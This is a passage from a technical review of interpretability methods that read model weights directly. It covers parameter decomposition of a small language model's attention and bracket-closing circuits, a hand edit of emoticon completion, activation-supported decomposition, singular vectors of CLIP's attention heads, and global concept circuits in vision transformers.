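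where $x_t$ and $x_{t'}$ are the normalized streams at the attending and attended positions, and $R_\tau$ is the rotation from the rotary position embedding. Braun and colleagues call this the data-dependent interaction strength. Their static interaction strength keeps the middle factor and replaces the two dot products with the lengths of $v_q$ and $v_k$. It also needs a sign for each part, which they take from the part's average activation on text, and they admit that this is cheating slightly.

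If the middle factor is 2, the query part's dot product on "is" is 3, and the key part's dot product on "it" is 4, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 to the score. On "she", where the key part's dot product is 0, the pair adds nothing, although its static strength is the same.

The two measures agree best when both parts are nearly always active. One such pair in the second layer has a strong static interaction at short distances in several heads. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing other query parts made no noticeable difference. Someone studying heads individually would have identified one previous-token head and missed the contribution of the others.

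The same query part also interacts with a key part for punctuation, newlines and some common words, this time more strongly at longer distances. That key part matters on only 16% of tokens. The static measure shows how far back each head could attend to a boundary, but not whether a given text has one there.

The static and data-dependent measures differ in a third case. One query part responds to most uses of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but usually matters only when "it", "there" or "here" comes earlier. The static measure identified two key parts that respond to those earlier words, and the data-dependent measure showed when the pairs acted. It also revealed a flaw in the model's method, because a verb sometimes attended to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The data-dependent strength alone doesn't determine the attention share, which also depends on the scores of the other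 positions.

### How the model closes a bracket

Given "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Braun and colleagues again used adversarial ablations to prune the decomposition to the parts needed for this prediction, which left 158 parts. They then removed groups of parts from the original model at the position of "v".

| Removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
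| Attention outputs in the second layer | 0.015 |
| Attention outputs in the third layer | 0.020 |
| Attention outputs in the fourth layer, except one | 0.498 |
| One MLP part in the third layer and one in the fourth | 0.046 |

In the second layer, "v" attends to "<" partly through the previous-token pair and partly through the key part for punctuation, which brings over the information that an angle bracket is open. In the third layer, the query parts respond in part to that information and select for an opening delimiter, so the two layers work in sequence. Removing the third layer's attention outputs raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model evidently still represented that something was open, but not which kind of bracket. The two MLP parts then favour ">" over other closing marks. The one fourth-layer output that was kept seems to act like a constant, and removing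 it ruins the prediction for reasons that probably have little to do with brackets.

A much smaller circuit of 14 parts also predicts ">" when everything else is switched off, but it fails completely under adversarial ablation. To show how misleading the easier test can be, Braun and colleagues removed the second layer's attention outputs from the 158-part circuit. With all the other parts off, the probability of ">" stayed at about 1, as if that attention layer didn't matter. With adversarial ablation it fell to 0.021, close to the 0.015 in the original model. They think the same problem affects much of the research that finds circuits by switching everything else off.

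The account of the 158 parts is still mostly a list of labels and connections. Braun and colleagues couldn't work out what one attention output was for, and they acknowledge that nobody can calculate the model's output from their attribution graph alone.

### Editing one part by hand

The decomposition also allowed them to change the model's behaviour by editing its weights directly. Several parts in the third layer's MLP matter almost only on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". Braun and colleagues took one of them and replaced its write direction $u$ with a direction $u'$ that promotes the token "o":

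$$W' = W + (u' - u)\,v^{T} .$$

The edited model completed emoticons as surprised faces, as the researchers had predicted before making the edit. If the circuits claim is right, this kind of prediction should be possible.

Braun and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank addition to a matrix. When trained on 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the hand edit on the text around emoticons, but more elsewhere. When trained on 947 examples, it had fewer in both places. Braun and colleagues say they cherry-picked the task because the model had parts devoted to it. Hand edits may be most useful when there is little training data or when someone needs to know exactly what has changed.

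### Tying parts to activation features

The network that assigns causal importances has eight layers and a width of 2,048, while the model it analyses has four layers and a width of 768. Because of this network's size and the adversarial search, scaling VPD takes a lot of compute. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) proposed a method that needs less compute, called activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD).

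ASPD pairs every rank-one part with a feature of the residual stream. A sparse encoder finds the features active at a token, about 32 on average, and only the matching parts are switched on. The matrix's output for input $x_t$ is then approximately

$$\hat y_t = \sum_c g_{t,c}\,(v_c \cdot x_t)\,u_c ,$$

where $g_{t,c}$ is 1 if feature $c$ is active and 0 otherwise. Training rewards the parts for reproducing the matrix's output and the features for reproducing the residual stream. The learning signal comes from the matrix itself, so it doesn't have to travel back through all the later layers.

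Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three models. In the first test, a language model had to identify which one of five texts didn't activate a given part, a task on which guessing would score 0.20.

| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder version | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, MLP input | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP output | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Qwen-3-8B, attention output | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.22 |

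They also deleted the parts that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the damage was confined to that feature. On Qwen, ASPD's deletions were 6.7 times as selective as deleting random parts, compared with 2.5 times for the transcoder version and 0.9 times for VPD.

The comparison with VPD needs some caution because Cao and colleagues used the same penalty settings for VPD on all three models, and Braun and colleagues warn that one of these penalties is very sensitive and often needs tuning. Cao and colleagues also tried a version that adjusts that penalty automatically, and report that their conclusions held.

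ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original matrix, and that the inactive ones be removable in every combination. Adding these requirements to the transcoder version generally made its results worse. The experiments therefore show that ASPD finds parts with clearer meanings, but they are weaker evidence that the model computes with those parts. Cao and colleagues' own analysis treats a transcoder as a special case of their method, so Braun and colleagues' doubts about transcoders presumably apply to it to some extent.

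For a whole-model test, they decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small into 442,368 parts and looked for the IOI circuit. They ranked connections from part 1 to part 2 by

$$\mathbb{E}\left[g_{t,2}\,(g_{t,1}\, v_1 \cdot x_t)\right]\,(u_1 \cdot v_2) .$$

The first factor is an average over text, and it suppresses connections between parts that are never active together. The second factor comes from the weights alone.

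In a known induction head, Cao and colleagues found a query part for names and a key part for tokens that follow names. Deleting the pair suppressed the head's usual attention pattern. Output parts from this head and from a duplicate token head were among the strongest inputs to an S-inhibition head, as Wang and colleagues' account predicts. Deleting a query-key pair in the S-inhibition head also suppressed the expected attention. These deletions edit the weights directly, so they are good evidence that the parts matter. But Cao and colleagues knew which heads to examine, and the decomposition was sometimes too coarse. It had a part for "a token after a name", but the circuit requires "the token after John". They also only partly understood several similar parts.

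### Reading CLIP's attention heads without images

The singular value decomposition, an older way to split a matrix, needs no training. It expresses any matrix as a sum of rank-one parts whose read directions are all at right angles to one another, as are their write directions. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, applied it to CLIP, a model that maps images and text into a shared space. They examined the last four of the 24 layers in its image encoder, which have 16 heads per layer and 64 singular values per head, for a total of 4,096 parts.

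Gentile and colleagues label each direction by projecting it into the shared space and comparing the result with CLIP's encodings of a large list of words and phrases. The closest single phrase can be incomplete, since a direction for "a red apple" might match only "apple" or only "red", so they build a short weighted list. At each step, their algorithm adds a phrase that explains some of what the list doesn't yet account for and resembles the phrases already chosen. For one direction in the last layer, the list starts with "pink red" (0.31), "red telephone" (0.16) and "red and white factors" (0.15).

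CLIP's text encoder plays much the same role here as the known tokens in Elhage and colleagues' tables. Gentile and colleagues report that strengthening or weakening individual directions made the model less sensitive to misleading cues and improved its classification without retraining. They also found that fine-tuning mostly changed the strength of existing directions and added few new ones.

Like the eigenvectors of bilinear layers, singular vectors are a poor fit for features in superposition. If a direction has two unrelated meanings, the preference for related phrases could also lead the analysis to describe only one of them. Like other readings of OV matrices, the analysis leaves out where a head attends. Gentile and colleagues note that a direction's real contribution depends on this and on how well the input matches the direction the head reads.

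### Global circuits in vision transformers

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, went back to transcoders but read their weights instead of tracing one input at a time. They trained cross-layer transcoders on three vision transformers. The connection from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big(\sum_l d_{s,l}\Big) \cdot e_t ,$$

where $d_{s,l}$ is what $s$ writes to layer $l$, $e_t$ is the direction that $t$ reads, and the sum covers the layers between them. Chen and colleagues call the resulting circuits global and input-invariant, since these weights are the same for every image.

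However, Chen and colleagues reduce interference by multiplying each weight by the share of cases in which both features are active, which they measure on images. To test the result, they ablated the ten most important upstream concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes and measured accuracy.

| Model | Intact | Random concepts removed | Chosen by raw weights | Chosen by co-activation | Chosen by both |
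|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised model | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The raw weights carry information, since they beat random choice in all three models. Combining them with co-activation works much better, especially in CLIP. The circuits that passed this test therefore depend on a set of images, even though their weights don't.

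Chen and colleagues also use the weights to look for shortcuts, meaning concepts that a model relies on even though they seldom appear with the class. They found "graffiti" for freight cars and "bird feeder" for hummingbirds, which earlier researchers had identified by other means. Interference can also produce a strong weight between concepts that rarely occur together, so researchers would have to ablate each suspected shortcut to tell the two apart. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their global graphs don't fully capture causal relations, that people still have to interpret the concepts, and that transcoders represent attention only indirectly.

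### Where each method uses data

| Method | Finding the parts | Labelling them | Testing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | Text, to train the parts and their importances | Texts on which a part matters | Ablations and edits on text |
| ASPD | Text, to train the parts and features | Texts that activate a part | Deletions from the weights, measured on text |
| Singular vectors of CLIP | None | A list of phrases, but no images | Image tasks, for the edits |
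| Global concept circuits | Images, to train transcoders and reweight connections | Images that activate a feature | Ablations on images |

Methods that use data to find the parts could miss computations that the data rarely trigger. VPD, for instance, treats a part as unused if its average causal importance is below one in a million. A mechanism that responds to a very rare trigger could fall below that threshold or end up in the unlabelled remainder. The singular vectors of CLIP don't have this weakness, but they have been labelled only for attention outputs in the last layers of one image encoder.
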